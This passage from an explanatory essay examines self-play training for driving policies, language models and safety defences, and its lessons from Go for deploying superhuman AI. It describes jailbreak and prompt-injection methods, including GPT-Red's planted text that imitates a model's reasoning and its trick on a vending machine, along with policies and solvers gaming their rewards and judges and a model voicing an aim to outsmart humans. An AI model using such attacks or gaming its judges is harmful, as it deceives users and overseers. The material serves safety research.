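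These errors matter more as a policy improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that once real driving mistakes became very rare, software bugs caused many of the remaining incidents. Most of the remaining cases of cars "leaving the road" came from tiny gaps in the digital road surface, some less than a millimetre wide. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their crashes and fixed the simulator. This method finds errors that cause visible crashes, but it would miss an error that makes dangerous driving look safe.

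Randomising the simulator can stop a policy from relying on exact details. Sisask and colleagues' early policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The policies could drive there after the team varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training, without giving the policy the values. But designers can vary only the features they think to include, so a policy that is robust to many steering systems may still never have encountered a police officer directing traffic.

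A learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, might supply some of the missing detail. It is usually trained on recordings of the real world. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest a related combination, self-play with camera images from a simulator built on real data. But recordings contain few crashes or near misses, so a learned model has to extrapolate in the situations where a driver most needs accurate predictions. Small errors also build up. If a model has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. Training an agent in the model can make this worse, because it favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

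There is still little evidence from real roads. PlusAI (2026), a company that develops self-driving trucks, says it uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters with other drivers. Its learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety system checks them for collisions and other basic problems before the truck follows one. This check can block an obviously dangerous manoeuvre, but it doesn't ensure that other drivers will understand what the truck is about to do. Nobody appears to have published a public-road crash rate for a policy trained mainly by self-play.

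## Language models that write their own training problems

A game or a driving simulator gives a learner situations to practise in and scores its actions. A language model that trains itself in mathematics or programming needs a source of new problems and a separate verifier, which is a procedure outside the model that decides whether an answer is right. A Python interpreter can check answers to questions about code, and a proof checker can check answers in formal mathematics.

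In most such systems, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to solve them, though one model may play both roles. In self-play Go, a rare position comes up only if both players happen to make the moves that lead to it. But a proposer can write any problem it can express, so it could directly write the kinds that ordinary practice misses. Whether it does depends on what it is rewarded for.

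### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in both roles on short Python programs. Every problem consists of a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. A program might double each number in a list and then sort the result, so that the input [3, 1] gives the output [2, 6]. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

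- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. In the example, [1, 3] would be as good an answer as [3, 1].
- **Induction:** The solver sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that must also work on the hidden half.

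In each round, the proposer receives a few earlier problems and a request to write something different. Python runs the new program, and the system rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages, or gives different outputs on two runs. The solver then makes several attempts at each problem, Python checks them, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. The process started from one program, which returns its input unchanged.

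The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A success rate of 0.5 therefore earns 0.5, while rates of 0 and 1 earn nothing. If the solver makes eight attempts, the highest possible reward is 0.875, for a problem it solves once. The idea is that the solver has nothing left to learn from a problem it always gets right, and has no successful attempt to learn from if it never gets the problem right.

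This rule is bad at finding severe blind spots. Suppose the solver succeeds only 1% of the time on some kind of problem, much as KataGo once failed on rings. In 92% of cases, all eight attempts would fail, so the proposer would usually get no reward for writing one of the most useful problems. Every problem that passes the checks has a correct answer, because Python has already run the program, but the reward doesn't distinguish a problem that exposes a blind spot from one that is hopelessly hard.

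The training improved scores on ordinary benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter coding model went from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, although none of its new training problems came from mathematics collections. On three coding benchmarks, it went from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its combined average was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

Learning to propose problems contributed little of this. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role of a similar model, the average fell by 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a comparable experiment in which the proposer's reward raised coding scores from 55.0% to 56.9%, but mathematics scores were 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on problems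 with checked answers.

*CompassPlay* also tests a different reward, which favours a problem if training on it would change the network in nearly the same direction as training on 32 mathematics problems that people wrote. This raised the mathematics average to 50.4%. A problem's difficulty does not show which skill it exercises, and this very small human sample supplied that information.

Python checks only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can contain almost anything. Zhao and colleagues found one example in which a Llama model stated an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage is weak evidence that the model had a settled goal, but the reward did not discourage the model from writing it.

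### The human data behind "zero data"

Researchers describe several of these systems as using "zero data", meaning that this stage of training adds no human-written problems or answers. But the systems start from language models already trained on enormous collections of human text and code. The Absolute Zero models could write working programs before the first round, unlike AlphaZero's network, which began with random values.

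The gain depends heavily on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues' method added 3.2 points to the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points to those of code-specialised Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Self-generated practice appears to build on abilities learned from human data, so a model that starts with fewer of them seems to gain less.

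### Other proposers and other judges

Later systems differ in who writes the problems, what judges the answers and what outside material they use. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model against each other. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws its problems from documents. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues), *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues) and *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues) followed in 2026. The last column of the table excludes the data used to train the starting language model.

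| System | What writes the problems | What judges the answers | Outside material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model that solves them | Python | One trivial program |
| R-Zero | A separate copy of the starting model | The solver's most common answer | None |
| SPICE | The model that solves them, with a document | The answer taken from the document | 20,000 documents |
| SPADE | The model that solves them, with a document and past tasks | Code that the model writes | Documents from a pretraining collection |
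| G-Zero | A separate proposer | No judge; training favours answers written with a hint | None |
| J-Zero | A separate proposer | A model that scores answers and keeps training | The scoring model's earlier training |

In SPICE, the proposer has an advantage over the solver because it writes each question and answer from a passage that the solver can't see. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts succeed. In tests, later proposers lowered a fixed solver's success rate from 55% to 35%, while later solvers raised the success rate against a fixed proposer from 55% to 85%. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 35.8% to 44.9%.

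The documents give the model a wider range of problems than it would produce without them. They also keep those problems to subjects people have written about, so this method covers human knowledge better than it covers superhuman situations.

SPADE's proposer writes small interactive worlds as Python programs, including the code that decides whether the solver has succeeded. It also writes a hint for each world. The proposer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus the solver's score without it. If the solver always fails alone and always succeeds with the hint, the reward is 1, where Absolute Zero's rule would give 0. An impossible task still earns nothing, because no hint helps. SPADE's rule is therefore better for finding blind spots, although it only works if the proposer can write a useful hint. When one model plays both roles, a misconception may affect the hint as well as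 the solution.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE averaged 5.3 points higher than the best method that used a fixed set of training worlds, across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also gained 13.9 points on one test of software tool use. The system checks that each world runs, but a program can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. Sisask and colleagues' driving policies learned to exploit a similar flaw by steering around the line at a red light.

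### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton cite as an example of learning from experience, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. This is one of the most reliable ways available to judge a program's output. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof was trained.

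People have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems, often in several ways, into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, searching through possible proof steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves. It learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

A mistranslated problem does little harm to the training. It may differ in meaning from the original, but it is still an exact statement, and proving or disproving it is still valid practice. If the training had relied on the original problems' answers, the program would have learned something false from the same mistake.

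For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them while it continues to attempt the original. Wu similarly trained KataGo for a week on one famous Go problem. Both methods move the training distribution toward the situation that matters, so they require knowing that situation and having time to practise before acting.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours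 for all six problems.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems have since solved problems that no person had solved. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies seeing it.

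By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result has a proof in Lean.

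No human record contained these results, so the models cannot have copied them whole. If Buckmaster is right, an important idea behind one of them still came from a person. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how much of the relevant training data their models generated, or how the models perform without it. AlphaProof makes it plausible that practice on self-generated, checked proofs played a large part in how the models learned to do this. But they also learned from human mathematics, and some of their success came from enormous searches at the time of use.

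The results are strong evidence that AI can reach beyond human knowledge, but weaker evidence about coverage. If each of 10,000 independent attempts at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a greater than 99.99% chance that at least one succeeds, and the proof checker can discard the failures. A system that makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its uses is just as likely to make at least one over 10,000 independent uses, and there may be no way to discard that mistake.

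### Narrower problems and wrong majorities

A model that is free to write any task may still produce little variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models for 1,000 tasks each without showing them examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a collection contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while a set of only 175 existing seed tasks scored 20.0. When the team used the full seed set to guide generation, the score rose to 29.1, which shows that the models could write more varied tasks but did not do so without that guidance.

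Training can narrow the range further. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's problems. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered only because the problems had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct two-word sequences. The problems also became harder for a fixed model to answer, apparently more because of their length than because they needed deeper reasoning.

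The remedy was to show the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and to include such examples in the solver's training. With about 11,600 human-written examples, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero and 56.0% for a model trained on the full collection of 232,000 examples. The variety and length of the generated problems also stayed stable. A little human data was enough to keep the proposer from drifting, which is encouraging if the aim is to cover subjects people already know.

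A perfect verifier doesn't prevent the generated problems from narrowing. One *CompassPlay* experiment gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and rewarded new theorems whose proofs had a similar effect on the network. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of the originals, many with only the names changed. Lean accepted the copies' proofs because they were correct. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

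R-Zero has a different weakness, because it treats the solver's majority answer as correct. If the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always choose the wrong one. Training then rewards the mistake and makes it more common. The proposer makes this worse, because its reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree with the majority, and a vote that split is weak evidence of the right answer. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% as R-Zero trained. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

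This is like two Go players sharing a misjudgement, except that the rules of Go still score the game correctly if one player ever captures the misjudged group. A vote can't correct the error in this way, because the faulty judgement also determines the score.

Errors like these help explain why progress often stalls. In Chu and colleagues' tests, R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked at the second iteration and then declined. Yu, Mou and colleagues describe a related method that raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third iteration. Further training brought little improvement or made the model worse.

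Stalling isn't inevitable, though. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that its system for questions about images was still improving at the fifth and last iteration, and J-Zero improved through all ten of its iterations. These experiments used fairly small models and short runs, so they are a poor guide to where the much larger runs at leading companies would level off.

### Model collapse

Training on self-generated text can fail even when the training uses no reward. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. The output gradually became less varied and then stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

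Rare material disappears first. Suppose a kind of sentence makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000. The chance that the sample contains no such sentence is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. The next model then has no example to learn from, and later generations can recover that kind of sentence only by chance generalisation. The same risk applies in each generation to the rare material that remains.

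This result depends heavily on discarding the old data. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching 100 times its first value after 100 generations. If each generation's data is added to everything that came before, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. The paper's experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

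Filtering the generated data also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that training on only the better examples could prevent the decline caused by training on all of them, even when an imperfect verifier selected the examples. AlphaProof and Absolute Zero both filter this way, so early warnings about model collapse apply to them only loosely.

But a filter can only remove examples, so it can't add a kind of problem that the proposer never writes, as the copied theorems show. Keeping human data brings back rare cases that people have recorded, but not cases that no one has ever met.

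### Tasks without a verifier

Self-generated training carries over well between subjects with checkable answers. Absolute Zero's programming puzzles improved mathematics scores. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) started even further from mathematics, with programs that learned board games by self-play. They turned the programs' searches into written explanations of each chosen move, its alternatives and the likely replies. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained on these explanations improved from 24.1% to 36.6% on six mathematics benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from learning to reason in steps and give a clear final answer, because the starting model had little training in either.

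Huang and colleagues also report broad gains in the R-Zero paper. Their training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter model's general reasoning score by 3.8 points. The general reasoning questions cover many subjects but still have fixed answers. They don't test tasks such as giving advice or writing a story, and the evidence on those tasks conflicts.

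G-Zero and J-Zero both applied R-Zero to the same 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. IFEval tests whether a reply follows instructions that a program can check, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Test | Before and after R-Zero, in the G-Zero paper | Before and after R-Zero, in the J-Zero paper |
|---|---|---|
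| AIME 2024 | 10.4% → 14.9% | 10.5% → 14.0% |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 43.1% → 37.6% | 46.4% → 50.5% |
| AlpacaEval | 8.9% → 8.0% | 12.9% → 18.4% |

The two teams report nearly identical results in mathematics but different results on everything else. They trained the models differently, and they probably also scored the replies differently, because their AlpacaEval scores differ even for the untrained model. Even in the more favourable results, R-Zero improved open-ended tasks by only 2.3 points on average, compared with 4.3 points for tasks with checkable answers. The gains in mathematics look solid, but they can't be relied on to spread to conversation.

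G-Zero tries to train on open-ended tasks directly, without a judge. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and the system measures how much the hint changes the probability of the answer the model gave without it:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)

If δ is 0.05, a typical value in the training data, the hint made each token (a word or part of a word) of the original answer about 5% less likely on average. The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger δ, because a hint that changes the answer a lot may contain something the model was missing. The model then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, using only the half of the examples with smaller δ.

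This formula doesn't measure whether the new answer is better, and a misleading hint can also change an answer a great deal. The G-Zero paper proves that an idealised version of the method approaches the best policy, but the proof assumes that the proposer explores widely enough and that few of the preferred answers are actually worse. These two conditions, good coverage and mostly correct labels, are the ones that tend to fail.

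The gains are small. After two rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 34.0% to 35.4%, and a Llama model's from 42.8% to 43.9%. Over 70% of Qwen's training examples were advice, writing and other open-ended tasks, yet its AlpacaEval score fell by half a point while its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. Llama instead gained 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and almost nothing in mathematics.

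The usual alternative is a learned judge, a model trained to score answers as people would. A solver can raise its score from such a judge without writing better answers. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested this weakness with 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, compared with 50% for guessing. With written criteria for each question, they reached 75%, and the best judge reached 84%. The team picked these pairs to be misleading, so judges do better on ordinary ones. But training teaches a solver to produce whatever scores highly, and it may give misleading answers far more often than people do.

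J-Zero keeps training its judge, so that the solver cannot outgrow it. It needs pairs of answers in which one is better, without asking the judge which. It gets them in two ways:

- **Different roles:** It prefers the solver's answer to the proposer's, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- **Smaller steps:** It prefers an answer that combines solutions to smaller parts of the task over one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

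Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its judgments matched the first kind of preference 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. They matched the second kind only 21% of the time in the first iteration, so most of those early labels were probably wrong. That rate was above 50% from the fourth iteration on and eventually reached 70% to 80%.

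J-Zero's resulting improvement on open-ended tasks is the largest of any system here. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on three such benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7 for R-Zero and 10.9 for G-Zero. The model still reached 16.4 with a frozen judge, so most of the gain didn't require the judge to keep learning. That judge was an existing scoring model that other developers had trained on preference data, so much of J-Zero's progress depended on training done outside the loop.

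The gains were also uneven. The AlpacaEval score rose from 6.2 to 28.6, while scores on the two parts of a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose only from 2.5 to 4.8 and from 0.9 to 2.2. Language models grade the answers in all three benchmarks. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but a solver that has learned to use formatting or tone to raise its score with one automatic judge could still get inflated scores from another.

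## What the Go results imply for deploying superhuman AI

Developers can't collect human examples of good conduct in the superhuman regime, but a system might be able to practise there before anyone relies on it. That hope needs three premises:

1. Training can generate the situations that only a superhuman system would meet.
2. When training generates a situation, the system learns to act well in it.
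3. In use, the system will stay within the kinds of situation that training generated.

If all of these are true, the system will act well once deployed, even in situations where nobody could have shown it how. Silver and Sutton make a similar argument, except that their agents would also keep learning after deployment.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

There is strong evidence that self-generated training reaches superhuman situations. AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that professionals hadn't known, and AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs beyond those people had given it. But the positions that Go programs misjudged were within ordinary human ability, since amateurs can handle rings and beginners learn ladders. A system's success on problems that defeat people is therefore poor evidence that it can handle problems people find easy.

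A designer also cannot find the gaps in a system's training by listing the hardest situations. Wu points out in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that self-play covers ordinary capturing races better than rings, although many of those races are difficult even for professionals who have studied them for a lifetime.

Practice in a situation often teaches the right behaviour, but not reliably. Starting a small share of training games from positions with rings stopped the original cyclic attack, but the defender trained through nine rounds of attack and defence still lost a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. When a language model trains on its own majority answers, more practice can make a mistake more common if most of its answers already contain it.

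The Go results most undermine the assumption that a system will stay within the situations it trained on. The cyclic attacker brought about rings in nearly every game, although they were very rare in self-play. Even friendly partners can take a system outside its training, as when people playing Hanabi in their usual way led self-play agents into situations the agents had no practice with.

A small amount of use outside the training distribution can cause most of a system's failures. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day, and 99.9% are of kinds it trained on. If it fails at one in 10,000 of those 999,000 familiar tasks and at half of the other 1,000, it will have about 100 failures on familiar tasks and 500 on unfamiliar ones.

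A supporter of the argument could drop the third premise and claim only that the system will generalise to any situation its training left out. This claim is more plausible, because KataGo plays well in many positions it has never seen. But its defeats show that a system can generalise very well across most of a game and still generalise very badly in one part of it.

### How deployment differs from Go

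Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because robustness should be easy to achieve there. Go programs are far stronger than people, and an attacker has few legal moves to choose from. Robustness also doesn't have to conflict with ordinary performance, since perfect play would be best against every opponent. AI systems deployed in the wider world lack most of these advantages.

| | Go | Open-ended deployment |
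|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete and fixed | Partly unknown, and they change |
| Simulator | Exact and cheap | Approximate, and often expensive |
| Outcome | Certain at the end of the game | Often delayed, disputed or unobserved |
| Actions | At most 361 points and a pass | Anything the system's tools allow |
| Failure in training | Costs only computation | Harmless in simulation, but not in real trials |

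The case that training can generate the right situations is weaker outside Go. Go's rules specify every legal move, but the designer of a simulator can accidentally leave out a kind of pedestrian or a change in the law. The case that practice teaches good behaviour is also weaker when outcomes are uncertain. If nobody learns for ten years whether a piece of advice was good, training has to rely on someone's estimate, and the system learns any error in it.

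A wider choice of actions also gives an attacker more ways to attack. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained could only place stones or pass, but someone who emails an AI assistant can write anything. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> sequences of twenty words.

KataGo lost millions of training games to itself without harming anyone, but mistakes by agents with access to real computers can affect other people. Scientific American reports that OpenAI admitted its role in a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had described an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions.

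Tseng and colleagues conclude that if developers can't make strongly superhuman programs robust in Go, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended applications. That is a reasonable inference about removing every weakness from a policy, but it is less convincing about whether a deployment can be safe enough. A Go program has to move every turn against an opponent who wants to beat it, whereas a deployed system can ask a question, decline a task or wait for a person, just as a self-driving car can usually brake. Its developers can also limit its permissions and run a separate monitor.

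### Who would find the gaps

One objection is that KataGo failed only because researchers set out to beat it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years without exploiting its weakness with ring-shaped groups. If most users of an AI system want it to succeed, they might rarely trigger its weaknesses.

Many deployed systems face attackers. An assistant that reads web pages and emails will sometimes read text written by people who want to steal its user's data. A change in the world can also make a rare situation common. A shipping system might have trained on one port closure in 10,000 simulated days, then encounter one every day for a month.

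The system's search for good plans can also lead it to bad plans that it overrates. Suppose it wrongly rates one bad plan in 10,000 above every good one. If it compares 1,000 plans, it has about a 10% chance of finding such a plan and choosing it. If it compares 100,000, it is almost certain to. More search usually finds better plans, but it also makes the system more likely to choose a bad plan by mistake.

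FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of the Go work, worries about the same problem when one AI system judges another. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) warn in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that a system in training may learn to exploit its judge's mistakes and become very capable at the wrong task. When people can assess the task themselves, it seems they can keep correcting the judge, so its weaknesses only increase the amount of human feedback that training needs. When the task is beyond human ability, people may not be able to tell which of the judge's ratings were mistakes.

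People have blind spots too. They fall for scams and optical illusions, and even champions sometimes make terrible moves. But KataGo loses games through mistakes an amateur would avoid, so replacing a person with such a system would remove some weaknesses and introduce new ones. Copies of a system also share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on all of them, while people differ more and can warn each other.

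The most encouraging finding from Go is that developers can close a known gap with relatively little computation. But someone has to find the gap first, and they may not tell the developer.

Some developers now use a lot of computing power to look for weaknesses in their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, its safety report on the model of that name, describes over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, roughly 13 times what the original cyclic attacker needed, and on faster processors. OpenAI also planned to keep searching during deployment and to fix and retest whatever it found. This reduces the chance that an outsider finds a serious gap first, but even a search that finds no gaps can't rule them out.

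### Whether more capability helps

Larger language models resist some attacks much better than smaller ones, but their advantage is smaller against others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how vulnerable Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were per unit of the attacker's computation. The largest model was 19.7 times less vulnerable than the smallest to GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. It was only 2.6 times less vulnerable to JailBroken, a set of prompting tricks that take little computation.

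Part of that improvement may come from the extra computation each attack on a larger model takes, rather than from greater robustness. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its size can protect it from an attacker with a small budget, but that doesn't mean it has learned to recognise attacks.

Developers can also give a model more time to reason before it answers, much as they can give KataGo more visits. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the adversarial attacks used. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell toward zero as reasoning time increased, but there were important exceptions.

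Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but the effect reversed when attackers could see the reasoning. Extra reasoning may make the final answer safer while adding more steps that could reveal something harmful. If each step has a 0.1% chance of doing so, a chain of 100 steps has about a 10% chance, and a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance.

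Longer reasoning also seems to work best when training has already prepared the model for something similar. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on images that an attacker had subtly altered. A model with only light training against altered images gained little from extra reasoning when the attack was strong. The benefit depended heavily on how close the attacked images were to the model's training data. Similarly, in Go, search fixed many of KataGo's mistakes but helped much less when the network misjudged a whole family of positions.

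The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. The results still show that capability brings some robustness, so the Go programs' weaknesses don't prove that every stronger system will be equally fragile. But the gains are too uneven for developers to assume that a more capable model will resist an attack they haven't tested.

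### Attackers and defenders that train together

Developers have begun to use self-play to look for weaknesses. One model trains to attack and another trains to defend, and as each improves, it gives the other harder practice. The aim is to train on many dangerous situations before they become common in use.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges whether the answer is harmful. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

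Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game. The proof assumes that the judge gives harmful answers a negative score and every refusal a score of 0. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at a Nash equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so at equilibrium no prompt can produce an answer that the judge considers harmful. The guarantee depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult in practice.

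Training both the attacker and the defender still helped. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model originally gave harmful answers 74% of the time. This fell to 51% after training on a fixed collection of attacks and to 37% after self-play.

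Liu and colleagues then tested the models with three attacks that adapt to their target. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, AutoDAN improves one with an optimisation procedure, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives the attacks' success rates before and after self-play training.

| Qwen 2.5 model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% | 88% → 62% |
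| 7 billion parameters | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% | 76% → 66% |

The defenders became more robust to attacks they hadn't trained on, but X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. This is probably partly because the self-play game consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the defenders never practiced against an attacker who builds up to a request gradually.

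Unlike a Go program, a language model can also become safer by becoming less useful. Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method with another defence, which nearly eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model but also reduced the share of harmless requests it answered from 92% to 0.4%. With self-play, that share stayed at about 95%.

OpenAI has used the approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. The attacker specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI agent reads.

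In each round of training, the system chooses a task for the defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing private data. GPT-Red tries draft attacks on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything outside the permitted area. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the original task.

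Attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the attackers in Go did. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, which encouraged it to look for the weaknesses of each.

One of the most effective attacks GPT-Red invented was text that imitates the defending model's private reasoning. The defender reads the text in a search result, mistakes it for its own earlier reasoning and follows the instructions in it. In one benchmark, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

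OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also tricked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into selling an expensive item for 50 cents. GPT-5.6 did much better than earlier models, but its results varied widely between tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
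|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 99.95% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Over 96% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | 100% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks left out of training | Just over 50% to 89% |

The last row is the most informative about coverage. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left whole sets of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding. The model's success on the held-out attacks and tasks is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on familiar attacks, but plenty of unfamiliar attacks still worked. Some of the apparent failures are grading errors.

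These tests differ from the ones the defended Go programs failed. GPT-Red finished training against models up to GPT-5.5 before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. In the competition's scenarios, it could adjust its attacks by querying GPT-5.6, which makes the test much harder than replaying old attacks. But in Go, the most damaging results came from attackers that trained further against the repaired program. Nobody appears to have published results from training an attacker further against GPT-5.6.

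GPT-Red's training leaves gaps too. It could change only one tool response or a limited set of files, whereas a real attacker might control several sources. Wallace and colleagues say it was trained less on images, longer conversations and requests for harmful content, and that people may find kinds of attack it hasn't found. Attackers in their experiments also exploited the graders. In one case, the defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers, other safeguards and monitoring alongside GPT-Red.

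### Mistaken judgement and mistaken aims

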